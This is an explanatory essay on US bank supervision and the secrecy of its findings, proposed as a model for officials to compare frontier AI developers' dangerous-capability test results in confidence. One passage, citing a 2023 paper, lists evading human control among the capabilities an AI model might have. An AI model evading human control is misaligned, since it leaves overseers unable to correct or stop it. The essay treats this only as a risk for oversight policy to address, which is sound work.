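# Confidential bank supervision as a model for handling AI capability findings

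## What bank supervisors do, and why AI thresholds raise a similar problem

Bank supervisors are government officials who continually examine individual banks and can require them to correct problems. In the United States, these officials, called examiners, read the internal papers of competing banks. They tell each bank what they find about it and keep most of the rest secret, legally classed as confidential supervisory information. A similar arrangement might help companies that build the most advanced AI models. If one company discovers that its model can do something dangerous, its rivals' models may be able to do the same, but no company is keen to show the others its test results. If officials could compare those results in confidence, as examiners compare banks, a discovery at one company could lead to checks at the rest.

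### Rules and examiners

Regulation and supervision are different jobs, though the same agencies often do both. Regulators write general rules, such as how much capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) a bank must hold. Supervisors check whether particular banks obey the rules, and they also judge each bank's "safety and soundness", meaning whether it manages its risks well and has the money and managers to cope with them. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* explains that this judgment is needed because no set of rules can anticipate every risk or every failure to manage one. Examiners do not run the bank. The Federal Reserve compares them to referees, who do not play but can warn a player, and warn more sharply the next time.

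Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks, state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and foreign banks' US operations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, examines state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System. *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators* (Perkins 2020) explains that a bank's main federal supervisor depends on its charter and whether it belongs to that system. State agencies also examine some banks, so one banking group can have several supervisors.

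These banks vary widely in size. At the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, eight US banking groups of global importance held $16.7 trillion in assets, while 3,316 community banking organizations together held $3.1 trillion. The eight global groups are the closer comparison for AI because only a few companies build the most capable models.

### One examination, from letter to follow-up

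Suppose examiners want to know whether a large bank could keep paying its depositors in a panic. The Federal Reserve breaks such an examination into six steps. Examiners first decide what to look at, based mostly on the bank's known and potential risks. They then send the bank a letter announcing the examination, listing the documents they want and naming the people they will interview. During the examination, they read those documents, test the bank's processes and meet its staff and managers. For a question about depositors, they would closely examine the bank's assumptions about how fast customers would withdraw their money, as Federal Reserve examiners did at large banks in late 2025. Afterward, they form an assessment, send the bank a written report, and later follow up on anything they told it to fix.

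The report may contain supervisory findings, which are weaknesses the bank must correct. The ordinary kind is a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA). A Matter Requiring Immediate Attention (MRIA) covers something more serious that the bank must put right as a priority. Both go in confidence to the bank's management and board of directors. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, a memo to the Federal Reserve's supervision staff from the two officials who head it, told examiners to describe each deficiency so plainly that a typical bank employee would know what it is and what its absence would look like. The written report must also match, in all material respects, what the examiners said at the closing meeting. (The latest version of the Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) dates from September 24 and includes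 guidance on further issues.)

Examiners are now expected to do less to check that a bank has fixed a problem. In 2023 the Federal Reserve said that examiners followed up to confirm that a repair was sufficient and worked as intended. Guynn and Williams now want examiners to rely on the bank's internal auditors, unless those auditors are ineffective or have not checked the repair, and to close the finding without waiting to see whether the repair lasts. If it fails, examiners can issue a new finding. This saves effort but makes the supervisor more dependent on what the firm reports about itself. That dependence would matter a good deal for AI, where the developer usually runs the tests.

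Examiners also assign ratings, which are secret. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 under a system called CAMELS, named after its six components: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They use a separate system for the largest banking groups, with ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Banks in satisfactory condition generally receive new ratings every 12 to 18 months, although a large bank typically undergoes several examinations a year.

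The Federal Reserve does publish totals. Large institutions, those with at least $100 billion in assets, had 457 open findings at the end of 2025, of which 121 were at the eight biggest groups, or about 15 each. The total two years earlier was 1,017, based on adding up figures in an older edition of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. The number fell by more than half, but outsiders cannot tell from the totals whether the banks improved or the examiners became more lenient, or which bank has which problem.

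### From criticism to order

Examiners can now also issue a supervisory observation, which is milder than a finding and which the bank may decline to act on. They cannot escalate an observation merely because the bank ignored it, but they can use the facts behind it when they set a rating, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), which the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote for its clients.

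If a bank leaves a finding uncorrected, or the weakness is serious enough, the agency can lower the bank's rating. A lower rating can hurt the bank even though it is confidential. A banking group that no longer counts as well managed may have to sign an agreement not to enter certain new financial businesses, or buy companies in those it is already in, without the Federal Reserve's approval. The Federal Reserve generally does not publish these agreements because doing so would reveal the poor rating, according to its *LISCC Supervisory Program Enforcement Actions Operating Manual* (2021), which is for staff who supervise the largest groups.

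The next step is an informal enforcement action. For a large bank this is usually a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank agrees in writing to fix specified weaknesses. The memorandum is not public and the agency cannot enforce it directly, but a bank that breaks it risks a further downgrade or a formal action. Formal actions are legally enforceable. They include written agreements, fines (up to about $2.07 million a day in the top tier in 2021) and cease-and-desist orders. A cease-and-desist order can also require a bank to take positive steps, such as improving its risk management. Most banks consent to formal actions. If one refuses, the Federal Reserve issues a notice of charges, an administrative law judge holds a hearing and recommends a decision, and the agency's Board decides. The Board must publish formal actions unless it decides that publication would be against the public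 interest, so the public usually learns of a bank's trouble only at this late stage.

One of these powers, prompt corrective action, already works as a threshold rule. When an insured bank's capital falls below levels fixed in advance, the law requires regulators to take certain steps and to consider others, and the steps get harsher as capital falls further. Regulators do not need the bank's consent, and the directives are public. Of the examiners' powers, this is the closest to the pause that some people want from AI developers, and it depends on capital, which banks calculate by common published rules.

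In 2026 the agencies made it harder for examiners to criticize a bank. Guynn and Williams limited findings based on safety and soundness to deficiencies that have significantly harmed a bank's financial condition, or would create a "significant probability of significant harm" to it if left uncorrected. The OCC and the FDIC adopted a comparable test by formal rule, in effect since November 2. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) requires an examiner who issues an MRA to identify either an actual violation of banking law or imprudent conduct that has materially harmed the bank or could reasonably be expected to harm it or the deposit insurance fund. An AI supervisor could not use this test unchanged, because a model that can break into computer networks may mostly endanger people outside the company that developed it, without harming that company's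 finances.

Another part of the 2026 guidance is easier to apply to AI. If a bank discovers a deficiency itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, Federal Reserve staff will presume that the deficiency warrants only an observation. This gives banks some reason to look for their own faults and admit them, and AI developers would need a similar reason.

### What an AI developer may find

A capability finding is a result showing what an AI model can do in a dangerous domain. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives four examples of dangerous capabilities: enabling a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons, spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out cyberattacks that could cause catastrophic harm, and evading human control. It stresses that these capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, so a developer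 may not know that its model has one until it tests for it. The paper also considers giving a supervisory authority the power to identify and punish developers that break safety standards.

An invented case illustrates the other terms. Developer A has promised that if one of its models can break into well-defended company networks without human help, it will pause further training until it has adequate safeguards. That level of ability is a capability threshold, a level set in advance at which the developer must add safeguards, pause or report. A's testers build twenty practice networks. With plain instructions, the new model gets into two. The testers then give it better tools, more time and repeated attempts, and it gets into fourteen. They conclude that the model has crossed the threshold.

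The result rose from two to fourteen because of elicitation, the effort and methods that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Differences in elicitation make developers' findings hard to compare. Rival B may have an equally capable model, test it with plain instructions, see two successes and honestly report that it is below the threshold. Banks can argue over the value of a loan, but they at least calculate capital by common rules.

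Now A has to decide whether to keep its promise, and the right choice seems to depend on facts it lacks. If B and another rival, C, have equally capable models and carry on, A's pause may achieve little, because attackers will soon get a comparable tool elsewhere. A will also have lost customers and some of its influence over how the technology develops. If B and C would stop too, the pause could give network defenders time to find and patch weaknesses, perhaps using the same models. If the rivals are a year behind, A can stop without losing much.

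Skeptics have a strong point that a promise to pause means little if it depends on what competitors do, since every developer can point to the others and continue. This is a better argument for binding all developers at once than for expecting any one of them to stop alone, and a rule that binds them all needs someone who knows what capabilities each has reached.

A has good reasons not to simply ask B and C. If A tells B that a model can get into fourteen networks, B learns that this level is within reach and may work harder to get there. The details of the elicitation are worth money to a competitor and would be worth even more to a criminal. If B learned of a coming pause, it would know when to launch a product. A also has no way to check what B tells it in return.

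### Three routes for the finding

A could publish its finding. Governments, network defenders and rival developers would all learn of the danger together, and outside researchers could challenge the result. But attackers would learn of the danger too, and the more A explained so that others could check its work, the more it would help them.

Or A could pass the finding directly to B and C. This would be fast, because engineers who build similar models would understand the result immediately and could repeat the test on their own within days. But it would also give competitors commercially valuable knowledge, and nobody could compel them to run the test or report the result honestly. Competitors who discuss when to hold back their products can also raise antitrust questions.

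The remaining possibility is for a supervisor to compare the firms in confidence. A reports its finding to officials, who test B's and C's models for the same ability, with elicitation at least as strong as A's, without telling either company what prompted the check. Bank examiners do something similar in a horizontal review, which examines one subject at several banks. A's rivals don't learn its methods, and B cannot avoid a finding by testing weakly. However, A gives up the chance to see for itself how its rivals compare. If the officials are slow, timid, or too close to the companies, neither the developers nor the public may find out until something goes wrong.

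That last drawback is serious for a pause rule. A bank can correct an MRA without knowing what examiners told other banks, but A, B and C would each be giving up something valuable on the understanding that the others were doing the same. Can a supervisor who compares developers in confidence support a threshold rule that binds several of them, if none of them may see the whole comparison?

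## The rule that keeps supervisors' findings secret

A US bank that receives a critical letter from the Federal Reserve may not show it to a rival, an investor or a possible buyer. The letter belongs to the Federal Reserve. This prohibition comes from Part 261 of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors revised in 2020. The FDIC and the OCC have similar rules for their own material, and in the summer of 2026 both proposed to relax them.

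### What counts as confidential

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records. *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR, 2020), the online text of Part 261, defines confidential supervisory information (CSI) as nonpublic information that the Board may withhold under Exemption 8 of that law. CSI includes information created or obtained to further the Board's supervisory, investigatory or enforcement work on any institution it supervises. This covers examination reports, supervisory letters and investigative requests for documents, so a bank may be unable to reveal even what officials have asked it about.

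The definition of CSI also covers "any information derived from or related to such information". A summary of an examination report is clearly derived from it. The limits of "related to" are less clear, and one commenter called the words vague and potentially too broad. The Federal Reserve Board (2020) kept the phrase in its final rule because it had always been in the definition and the Board knew of no trouble with it in practice. Information also remains CSI when it appears in another document. If the minutes of a directors' meeting discuss the bank's rating in one paragraph, that paragraph is CSI no matter who holds the minutes, and so is any other passage that would reveal the rating.

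Documents that a bank prepares for its own purposes and keeps in its possession are not confidential supervisory information (CSI) unless they contain CSI, though the Board's copies of the same documents are. The OCC (2026) uses a business plan to illustrate a similar exception in its proposed rule. The bank may share the copy on its own computers, but the copy it gave to examiners is CSI. Without such an exception, a bank could lose control of its own records by giving them to an examiner.

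The rule is harder to apply when a bank writes something because of what examiners told it. For example, examiners might criticize a bank's forecasts of deposit withdrawals, and its treasurer might then write a new forecasting manual that never mentions the criticism. When the Board invited comments on its draft rule in 2019, one commenter asked whether everyday documents of this kind are CSI. The Board declined to clarify, preferring that banks and their supervisors settle such questions case by case. According to Simpson Thacher's memo *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), the exceptions in the 2026 proposals may not help much either. They work for simple cases like the business plan, but the line remains unclear for internal documents that discuss regulatory problems.

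### Who owns it and who may see it

CSI remains the Board's property no matter who holds it. Nobody who holds it may disclose it, or use it for an unauthorized purpose, without prior written permission from the Board's General Counsel. Some commenters wanted the ban to cover only disclosure, but the Board kept the ban on unauthorized use to stop people from profiting personally from the information. Board staff may share nonpublic information only with colleagues who need it for their official duties, unless the rules or a specific authorization allow more.

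A federal statute lets the Board disclose CSI to any person it considers proper. In 2020, the Board rejected a suggestion that it release CSI only when withholding it would be "manifestly contrary to the public interest". Although the secrecy protects banks, a bank cannot release its own rating or veto the Board's decision to release it.

A bank has standing permission to share CSI with its directors, officers and employees, and with those of its affiliates (companies under common control with it), when this is "necessary or appropriate for business purposes". The permission also covers its outside lawyers and auditors, who may see what they need for their work. The Board had planned to make them sign special agreements, but dropped the idea after commenters pointed out that professional duties already bound lawyers and auditors to confidentiality.

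Consultants, contractors and technology companies face more conditions. A bank may show them confidential supervisory information (CSI) only if they need it for work under a written contract with the bank and promise in writing to protect it and use it for nothing else. The bank must keep a log of what it showed them and give the log to the Federal Reserve on request. Anyone else who wants CSI must apply to the Federal Reserve's General Counsel and show a "substantial need" that outweighs the need for confidentiality.

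The list of permitted recipients excludes rival banks, but some recipients may work for several banks. A consulting firm might help one bank repair a weakness and then advise a competitor on the same subject. The firm has promised in writing not to use the first bank's CSI for the second, but its consultants cannot forget what they have read, and a log of disclosures won't record how they later use it.

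### The law behind the rule

Exemption 8 covers information contained in, or related to, reports on the examination, operation or condition of financial institutions. Courts read it broadly to prevent bank runs and keep banks candid with their examiners. In *Williams & Connolly v. OCC*, a 2014 case that the OCC cites, a federal court concluded that the words "related to" cast "a wide net of non-disclosure" over any document logically connected to such a report.

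The exemption lets an agency refuse a request for records, but it does not require banks to keep supervisors' findings secret, so the agencies need their own regulations for that. Under Part 261, the Board withholds exempt records only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure.

Litigants can demand documents that the public could not get under FOIA. Shareholders who sue a bank for hiding its troubles, for example, will want the examiners' letters. The agency can resist by claiming the bank examination privilege, which courts developed to protect frank communication between examiners and banks. The privilege belongs to the agency, so the bank cannot waive it by handing over the letters.

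A federal appeals court set out the main limits of this privilege in 1992, in *In re Subpoena Served upon the Comptroller of the Currency*. The privilege protects opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material. A judge can order disclosure even of opinions, after weighing how relevant the document is, whether the evidence is available elsewhere, how serious the case is, what part the government plays in it, and whether disclosure would make officials timid in future. A litigant should therefore find it easier to get an examiner's figures on bad loans than the examiner's opinion of the people who made them.

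A company that shows legal advice to an outsider normally risks losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. Under section 1828(x) of Title 12 of the US Code, a bank can give a banking agency its own privileged documents, such as legal advice, and still withhold them from other people. AI developers would probably want similar protection before showing officials what their lawyers had written about a dangerous model.

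The protection does not give banks a right to know who else receives their privileged documents. In 2019 a commenter asked the Federal Reserve Board to notify a bank of any subpoena or court order for such documents. The Board declined because notice could reveal another agency's pending action against the bank and, in some grand jury cases, would be illegal.

People who leak CSI may face enforcement action by the agency and, in some cases, prosecution. Section 641 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to steal government records or other things of value, or to knowingly convert them to one's own use. The Board said in 2020 that prosecution might be appropriate when someone meant to steal or convert CSI, but that accidental disclosures were not crimes. It cited, among other cases, a 2019 appeals court decision, *United States v. Blaszczak*.

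That legal basis has since weakened. When the same court reconsidered *Blaszczak* in 2022, the Justice Department itself argued that confidential government information typically counts as property under the fraud laws only if it has economic value in the government's hands, and that a related analysis applies to section 641. The OCC now proposes to delete the mention of criminal penalties from its rule and expects to refer leaks to prosecutors only in extraordinary circumstances, though it would keep its own enforcement powers.

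### How supervisors pass findings to one another

Federal Reserve staff may give confidential supervisory information to the OCC, the FDIC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and state bank supervisors for any legitimate supervisory or regulatory purpose, even if those agencies haven't asked for it. The Federal Reserve also has standing arrangements with other departments for enforcing laws on lending discrimination and employee benefits. Most other agencies, including the police, must write to the General Counsel, explain why they need the information and cannot get it elsewhere, and promise not to pass it on.

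A bank may also give another of its supervisors internal documents that contain CSI, such as the minutes of directors' meetings, if its contact at the Federal Reserve agrees. This permission does not cover the examination report itself. The Board considers sharing the report its own job, because it wants to check that the information is relevant to what the other agency supervises.

Under a separate regulation, 12 CFR 211.27, the Board may share supervisory information with foreign bank supervisors if it decides that doing so is appropriate for supervisory or regulatory purposes and will not prejudice US interests. Where necessary, it must first get the foreign authority to agree to keep the information confidential as far as the law allows. Three commenters asked in 2019 for a procedure that would let banks give CSI directly to foreign supervisors, but the Board preferred to judge such disclosures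 case by case.

Officials in several agencies, and in more than one country, may know about a bank's weakness while its competitors know nothing. Each extra copy of that information must also be protected. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that the US agencies announced limits in July 2026 on sending and storing highly sensitive supervisory information, with on-site reviews as one alternative.

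### Four disclosures a bank might want to make

A bank in merger talks needs the General Counsel's permission to tell the other side that its rating is 2, because the rating is CSI and a merger partner is not on the list of permitted recipients. The bank can't hint at the rating either, since anything that would reveal it is also CSI. A commenter complained in 2019 that the ban kept buyers from understanding the weaknesses they would have to repair. The Board replied that the question needed more thought and a consistent answer from all the banking agencies. The OCC has long allowed such disclosures in some deals involving troubled banks, and it now acknowledges that buyers' strong need for CSI tempts people to evade the restrictions.

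In 2019, commenters asked the Federal Reserve Board to let banks that had been through the same horizontal review compare their letters, arguing that this would help banks improve their practices and meet supervisors' expectations. The Board refused because a competitor could misuse market-sensitive information in the letters. It also pointed out that examiners fit their feedback to each bank's risks and activities, so one bank might misapply advice meant for another.

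The worry about misapplied advice is the weaker of these objections, because banks would probably notice that their businesses differ. The worry about misuse is harder to answer. It would be just as serious for AI, because a letter could reveal a developer's elicitation methods.

A bank has more freedom to disclose a weakness it found itself. If its auditors discover that its deposit forecasts are wrong, their report is the bank's own business document, and Part 261 does not stop the bank from telling investors about the problem. The bank may not add that examiners agreed with the auditors or issued a finding. If examiners noticed the problem first, the bad forecasts are still a fact about the bank's business, but the documents it wrote in response may contain or reveal CSI.

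Securities law can conflict with this secrecy because it can require a company to tell investors about important problems. In 2019 a commenter asked the Federal Reserve Board to let banks disclose confidential supervisory information whenever they determined that securities law required it, and the Board did not agree. In its 2026 proposal, the OCC concedes that there is an "inherent tension" between the two sets of rules and asks how to reconcile them.

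Finally, a bank that receives a subpoena for its examiners' letters must promptly tell the Board's General Counsel and explain the rules to whoever issued the subpoena. Someone from the bank must then appear at the appointed time and "respectfully decline" to produce the letters, unless the Board has authorized disclosure or a federal court has ordered it after giving the Board a chance to object.

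A litigant who wants the letters should instead apply to the Board. The litigant must describe narrowly what they need, show that equivalent information is not available elsewhere, and promise to seek a protective order, a court order that keeps the material confidential. The litigant can still demand the bank's own loan files from the bank in the usual way, unless the files contain CSI.

### What the FDIC and the OCC want to change

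The FDIC has had the strictest of the three rules. A bank may give certain examination materials to its parent company, but it needs the FDIC's approval to share CSI with almost anyone else outside the bank. FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a proposal published on June 30, says that the agency routinely approves many requests to share CSI, so the requirement causes delay without achieving much. The proposal would let banks share CSI for business purposes with affiliates and, under confidentiality agreements, with several kinds of outsiders, including their lawyers, auditors and majority shareholders.

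The OCC published its own proposal on August 5, arguing that its current rule gives too much weight to secrecy and too little to banks' business needs and the public's ability to hold the agency accountable. The proposal would let a national bank disclose CSI without approval in six situations, but only when disclosure is necessary or appropriate "for the efficacy of the supervision process". As written, that test is narrower than the FDIC's business purpose test.

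| Disclosure | Federal Reserve rule of 2020 | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a possible merger partner | Needs permission | Up to three in five years; no limit once there is a written merger agreement | Up to three per transaction, during good-faith negotiations |
| To service providers | Contract, need for the information, written promises and a log | Contract, business purpose and confidentiality agreement | US companies only; contract, business need, log, confidentiality agreement and consent to OCC enforcement |
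| To a candidate for a senior executive job | Needs permission | After a job offer | One candidate at a time, with approval from the bank's directors |
| To a trade association that combines and anonymizes it | Needs permission | No exception yet; the agency asks for comments | Yes, in collections lasting up to three months |
| After 25 years | No special rule | Banks may disclose it unless the FDIC tells them otherwise | The OCC releases it on request unless it has good cause to refuse |

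The merger exceptions would matter most to competitors. The FDIC's exception applies only if the possible partner is also an insured bank, which may well be a rival. If talks with three banks fail, all three will have learned something about the seller's problems. Both proposals try to limit the spread of this information with confidentiality agreements that the agency could enforce in court. The OCC's version also requires the recipient to return or destroy the information once the purpose for sharing it has ended, but executives will remember much of what they have read.

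The OCC would impose further conditions on a merger partner. It must acknowledge that the examiners did not write their findings to help it assess the deal, waive any claims against the OCC if they turn out to be wrong, and agree not to mention the CSI in the merger contract. The last condition is meant to protect the examiners. If a sale depended on the bank keeping a particular rating, both sides would have a reason to press them for it. (Simpson Thacher gives the OCC's limit as two partners, but the OCC's own explanation allows three.)

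Under the OCC's terms, a service provider such as a consulting firm would have to accept OCC regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing the work itself. Providers may object, and Simpson Thacher expects the requirement to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors. The FDIC asks whether it should require something similar but has not proposed it.

The OCC's trade association exception would let banks compare their treatment indirectly. Several banks could give CSI to a nonprofit organization, such as a trade association, a university or a think tank. The organization would remove the names, combine the data and publish the result. A trade association could also use the data to argue for its members' interests, for example by showing that examiners treat similar banks differently. It could not share the data with names attached without the OCC's agreement.

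Removing names may not hide much when the group is small. If eight banks contribute and only one has recently entered a particular business, competitors may recognize it. The FDIC has not yet proposed a similar exception, apparently partly because of such problems. It asks how to keep readers from identifying the banks and whether the sharing would raise antitrust concerns. Anonymity would be even harder for leading AI developers because there are so few of them.

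The OCC would also replace prior approval with a notice period when a bank wants to give CSI to another federal agency. The bank would send the OCC a notice and a copy of the information, and could share the information if the OCC did not object before the period ended. The period would start when the OCC acknowledged the notice, and would last 15 calendar days for the Federal Reserve or the FDIC and 30 days for other agencies. Every agency except the Federal Reserve would have to demand the information, and agencies other than the Federal Reserve and the FDIC would also have to agree in writing not to disclose it.

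The agencies offer similar reasons for relaxing secrecy after 25 years. By then, according to the OCC, most of the people involved will have left and most of the criticisms will no longer apply, so publication is unlikely to discourage frank discussion. Publication could also help outsiders judge how well the agency supervised banks. The OCC asks whether it should publish some findings and ratings after a different period, perhaps in anonymized or aggregated form.

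The OCC is considering a bolder change, not yet in its proposed text, that would let a bank show CSI directly to another bank or its holding company, for example to share good practices or hold the government accountable. The recipient might have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the first bank might have to send the OCC a copy within 15 days after the disclosure. The Federal Reserve refused to allow something similar in 2020. The OCC worries that banks might pressure one another to disclose CSI and would then be less candid with examiners.

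Neither the OCC's proposal nor the FDIC's was law when their comment periods closed on October 5, 2026. FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) had moved that agency's deadline from August 31. The existing rules bind banks until final ones take effect. The Federal Reserve did not join either proposal, and on August 19 Simpson Thacher described a change to the Fed's rule only as a possibility.

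If only the OCC and the FDIC change their rules, whether a weakness is secret could depend on which agency wrote the letter. A national bank might be allowed to show a merger partner the OCC's criticism of its deposit forecasts, while its parent company would have to withhold a Federal Reserve letter about the same forecasts. The OCC warns that its exceptions do not release banks from other regulators' restrictions.

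### What one bank can learn about another

Under the Federal Reserve's current rule, a bank may not tell a rival what examiners found, how they rated the bank, or what they asked for in an investigation, even in summary. The ban applies to anyone who holds the information, including the bank's consultants and former employees. A rival could lawfully learn these things only if the Board or its General Counsel allowed it, or if a federal court ordered disclosure.

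Banks can still learn about each other from information the rule doesn't cover. A bank can read a competitor's published accounts and any public enforcement order against it. The competitor may also share facts from its own business records, as far as antitrust and other laws allow. If a competitor suddenly hires a large team to rebuild its deposit forecasts, its rivals may suspect that examiners criticized the old ones. The Federal Reserve Board also publishes general findings from its examinations, including horizontal reviews, in its regular reports on supervision.

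Part 261 also does not stop examiners from using what they learned at one bank to decide what to examine at another. They can look for the same weakness and issue a finding about it, provided they do not reveal where they first saw it. An AI supervisor would need the same freedom to test developers B and C after developer A reported that its model could break into fourteen practice networks.

Oddly, the bank rule would let the company that discovered the danger speak more freely than rivals that tested for it later. A's original test result would be its own business record, so A could send it to B or publish it, unless another law prevented this. But if B then ran the test because officials had asked for it, B's report to them would probably be CSI, and B would need permission to tell A what it had found.

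A company deciding whether to pause would need that answer, so an AI rule would have to specify in advance what officials must tell the company.

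## Why bank findings are kept secret, and what publication changes

Defenders of secrecy in bank supervision argue that it makes banks more candid, keeps depositors from panicking, denies rivals an advantage, and lets examiners criticize a bank early. An AI supervisor could use some of these arguments, but not the one about panic, because AI developers have no depositors who might withdraw their money overnight.

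### Four arguments for secrecy

Examiners depend on bankers to be candid about their banks' weaknesses. Bankers will explain less if customers and investors may later read what they said, so secrecy should give examiners better information. In 2020, the Federal Reserve Board called this candor the key purpose of the bank examination privilege. *Transparency and Confidentiality* (2014), a law review article, warns that disclosure through FOIA, subpoenas or Congress could make financial institutions reluctant to give regulators data voluntarily.

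Bank examiners can read loan files and question staff, and they often find bad news that managers have not volunteered. Secrecy probably matters most for things that examiners would not know to ask about, such as a manager's private doubts about a forecast. Similarly, an engineer at an AI developer may suspect that a model could do much better on a test with different tools, but officials can't demand a document about this suspicion if nobody has written one.

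One argument for secrecy is that it helps prevent bank runs. Banks lend money for years but promise many depositors that they can withdraw theirs at any time. If depositors learn that examiners have criticized a bank, enough of them may withdraw to ruin it, even if it could have fixed the problem. On this argument, the criticism should stay private while the bank fixes it. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general version, drawn from earlier economists. Deposits work as money because people accept them without investigating the bank, and this is easier when the bank's affairs are opaque.

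Secrecy has a drawback, because depositors and investors cannot move their money away from risky banks if they don't know which ones are risky. Insured depositors have little reason to run anyway, but uninsured depositors could lose money if the bank fails, so it is hard to see why its troubles should be kept from them.

Another argument for secrecy is that examination records can describe a bank's plans and weak points, which competitors could use to win its customers. This is a good reason to remove commercial secrets before publishing a document, but a weaker reason to withhold all of it. A rating of 4 reveals no business plan, although a competitor might still use it to frighten customers away. Of the four arguments, this one applies best to AI, because a developer's elicitation methods are valuable to both competitors and criminals.

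The last argument for secrecy is that it should let examiners criticize banks sooner. Weaknesses are easiest to repair early, when the evidence is still uncertain. If examiners know that the public will read their criticism, they may wait until they are sure, for fear of causing the failure they want to prevent. The OCC says that poorly controlled disclosure would discourage it from giving banks the criticism they need.

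However, secrecy also means that nobody outside will know if an examiner's letter came late or was too mild. If examiners care about their reputations, publicity might make them act sooner. A 1989 change in US law let economists test this, at least for formal orders.

### What happened when orders became public

US regulators have issued formal enforcement orders against banks since 1966, but for more than two decades they did not have to publish them. In the early 1980s bank failures drained the FDIC's insurance fund, and its chairman, William Isaac, wanted depositors and investors to do more to discipline banks. The failure of Continental Illinois in 1984 cost the FDIC $1.1 billion. The next year, the agency proposed publishing its orders. Banks warned of runs, only 57 of the 768 letters the agency received supported the plan, and the proposal stalled. In August 1989, during a wave of savings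 and loan failures, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, which required regulators to publish their final orders.

Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions*, compared orders from before and after the law. They could not get the older orders through FOIA requests. After 1989, however, regulators also had to publish a notice when they ended an order, even one they had issued in secret. Each notice named the bank and gave the order's original date. Kleymenova and Tomy used these notices to reconstruct part of the secret record, and began with a sample of 1,893 severe orders from both periods.

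One study found that regulators were five times more likely to issue an order against a bank once a law required them to publish it. Regulators also relied more on publicly available figures. Before the law, a bank with many bad loans (at the 75th percentile) was 1.27 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with few (at the 25th). Afterward, it was 1.81 times as likely. A 2020 version of the study found a smaller shift, from 1.48 to 1.75, according to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth.

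The 2020 version also reports that, after the law, regulators were 40 percent more likely to issue orders in places with higher news circulation and intervened 31 percent faster there. This is good evidence that publicity itself mattered, because the law applied everywhere but news circulation varied. The orders also became 46 percent longer and harder to read, with more boilerplate, which suggests that regulators were writing partly to protect themselves.

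Publishing the orders had mixed effects on banks. In the 2019 draft, deposits at banks under public orders fell by 3.2 to 7 percent relative to those at banks under secret ones, and uninsured deposits fell sharply. The banks' capital and loan quality improved. But in the 2020 version, banks under public orders were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks under secret ones, and those that failed did so almost nine months sooner.

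The exact numbers deserve some caution because the notices omit any order that ended before August 1989, including orders against banks that had already failed. This gap could make the rise in orders look larger, and the later failures look faster, than they were. To limit the problem, the 2019 draft used only the last four years before the law, since orders usually took two to four years to resolve. The economists later added some orders from 1983 and 1984 that they found in the National Archives. The savings and loan crisis might also have made regulators stricter regardless of the law, but *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021) checked for this and found that its results held. The main findings about regulators also appear in the version published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022).

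So depositors do react to bad news, as the argument about runs predicts. It is less clear that this is harmful. The study cannot show whether publicity destroyed some banks that would have recovered or hastened the end of doomed banks that would have cost the insurance fund more if they had stayed open.

The argument about early criticism has less support, since regulators acted sooner and more often when the public could see their orders. But the law applied only to formal orders, which usually come after private criticism has failed. Examiners who issue public orders promptly might still hesitate to criticize a bank early if they also had to publish every letter.

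The regulators' greater reliance on public figures suggests a risk for AI oversight. Officials who expect the public to judge them may prefer to act on evidence the public can check, such as a published test score, even if their own confidential tests are better.

### What examiners know that investors don't

If examiners only repeated what was in a bank's published accounts, there would be little point in keeping their ratings secret or in publishing them. Most early studies found that the ratings added little to what markets already knew. *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors* (DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues, 1998) reached a different conclusion by separating the public and private parts of each rating.

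The economists started with 3,992 examinations of 1,079 national banks between 1986 and 1995. They used a statistical model to predict each bank's rating from its published accounts, and the rating the model gave as most likely was correct 79 percent of the time. They treated the gap between the actual rating and the model's expected rating as the examiners' private information. If the actual rating was worse than expected, the examiners presumably knew something bad about the bank.

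They then looked at subordinated bonds issued by the banks' parent companies, 61 in all, from 1989 to 1995. Holders of these bonds are among the last creditors to be paid if the company fails, so the prices are sensitive to the risk of failure. Investors demand a risk premium, which is interest above what the US government pays. If examiners knew about trouble before investors did, the premium should rise in the months after an examination, as investors learned of it.

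Examiners' recent bad news predicted increases in the premium up to nine months ahead. Their good news predicted nothing, probably because managers are quick to announce good news themselves. The effect of bad news was fairly large. An increase of one standard deviation went with a rise in the premium of about 0.28 percentage points, or 13 percent of the average, in the quarter being measured. The published version, *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (DeYoung et al., 2001), also concludes that investors take account of what regulators are likely to do about the news.

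This knowledge becomes less useful with time. An earlier study that DeYoung and colleagues cite found that ratings less than six months old predicted a bank's distress better than financial ratios did, but that older ratings did worse. Findings about an AI model could lose their value even faster, because developers may improve the tools around it or release a successor within months.

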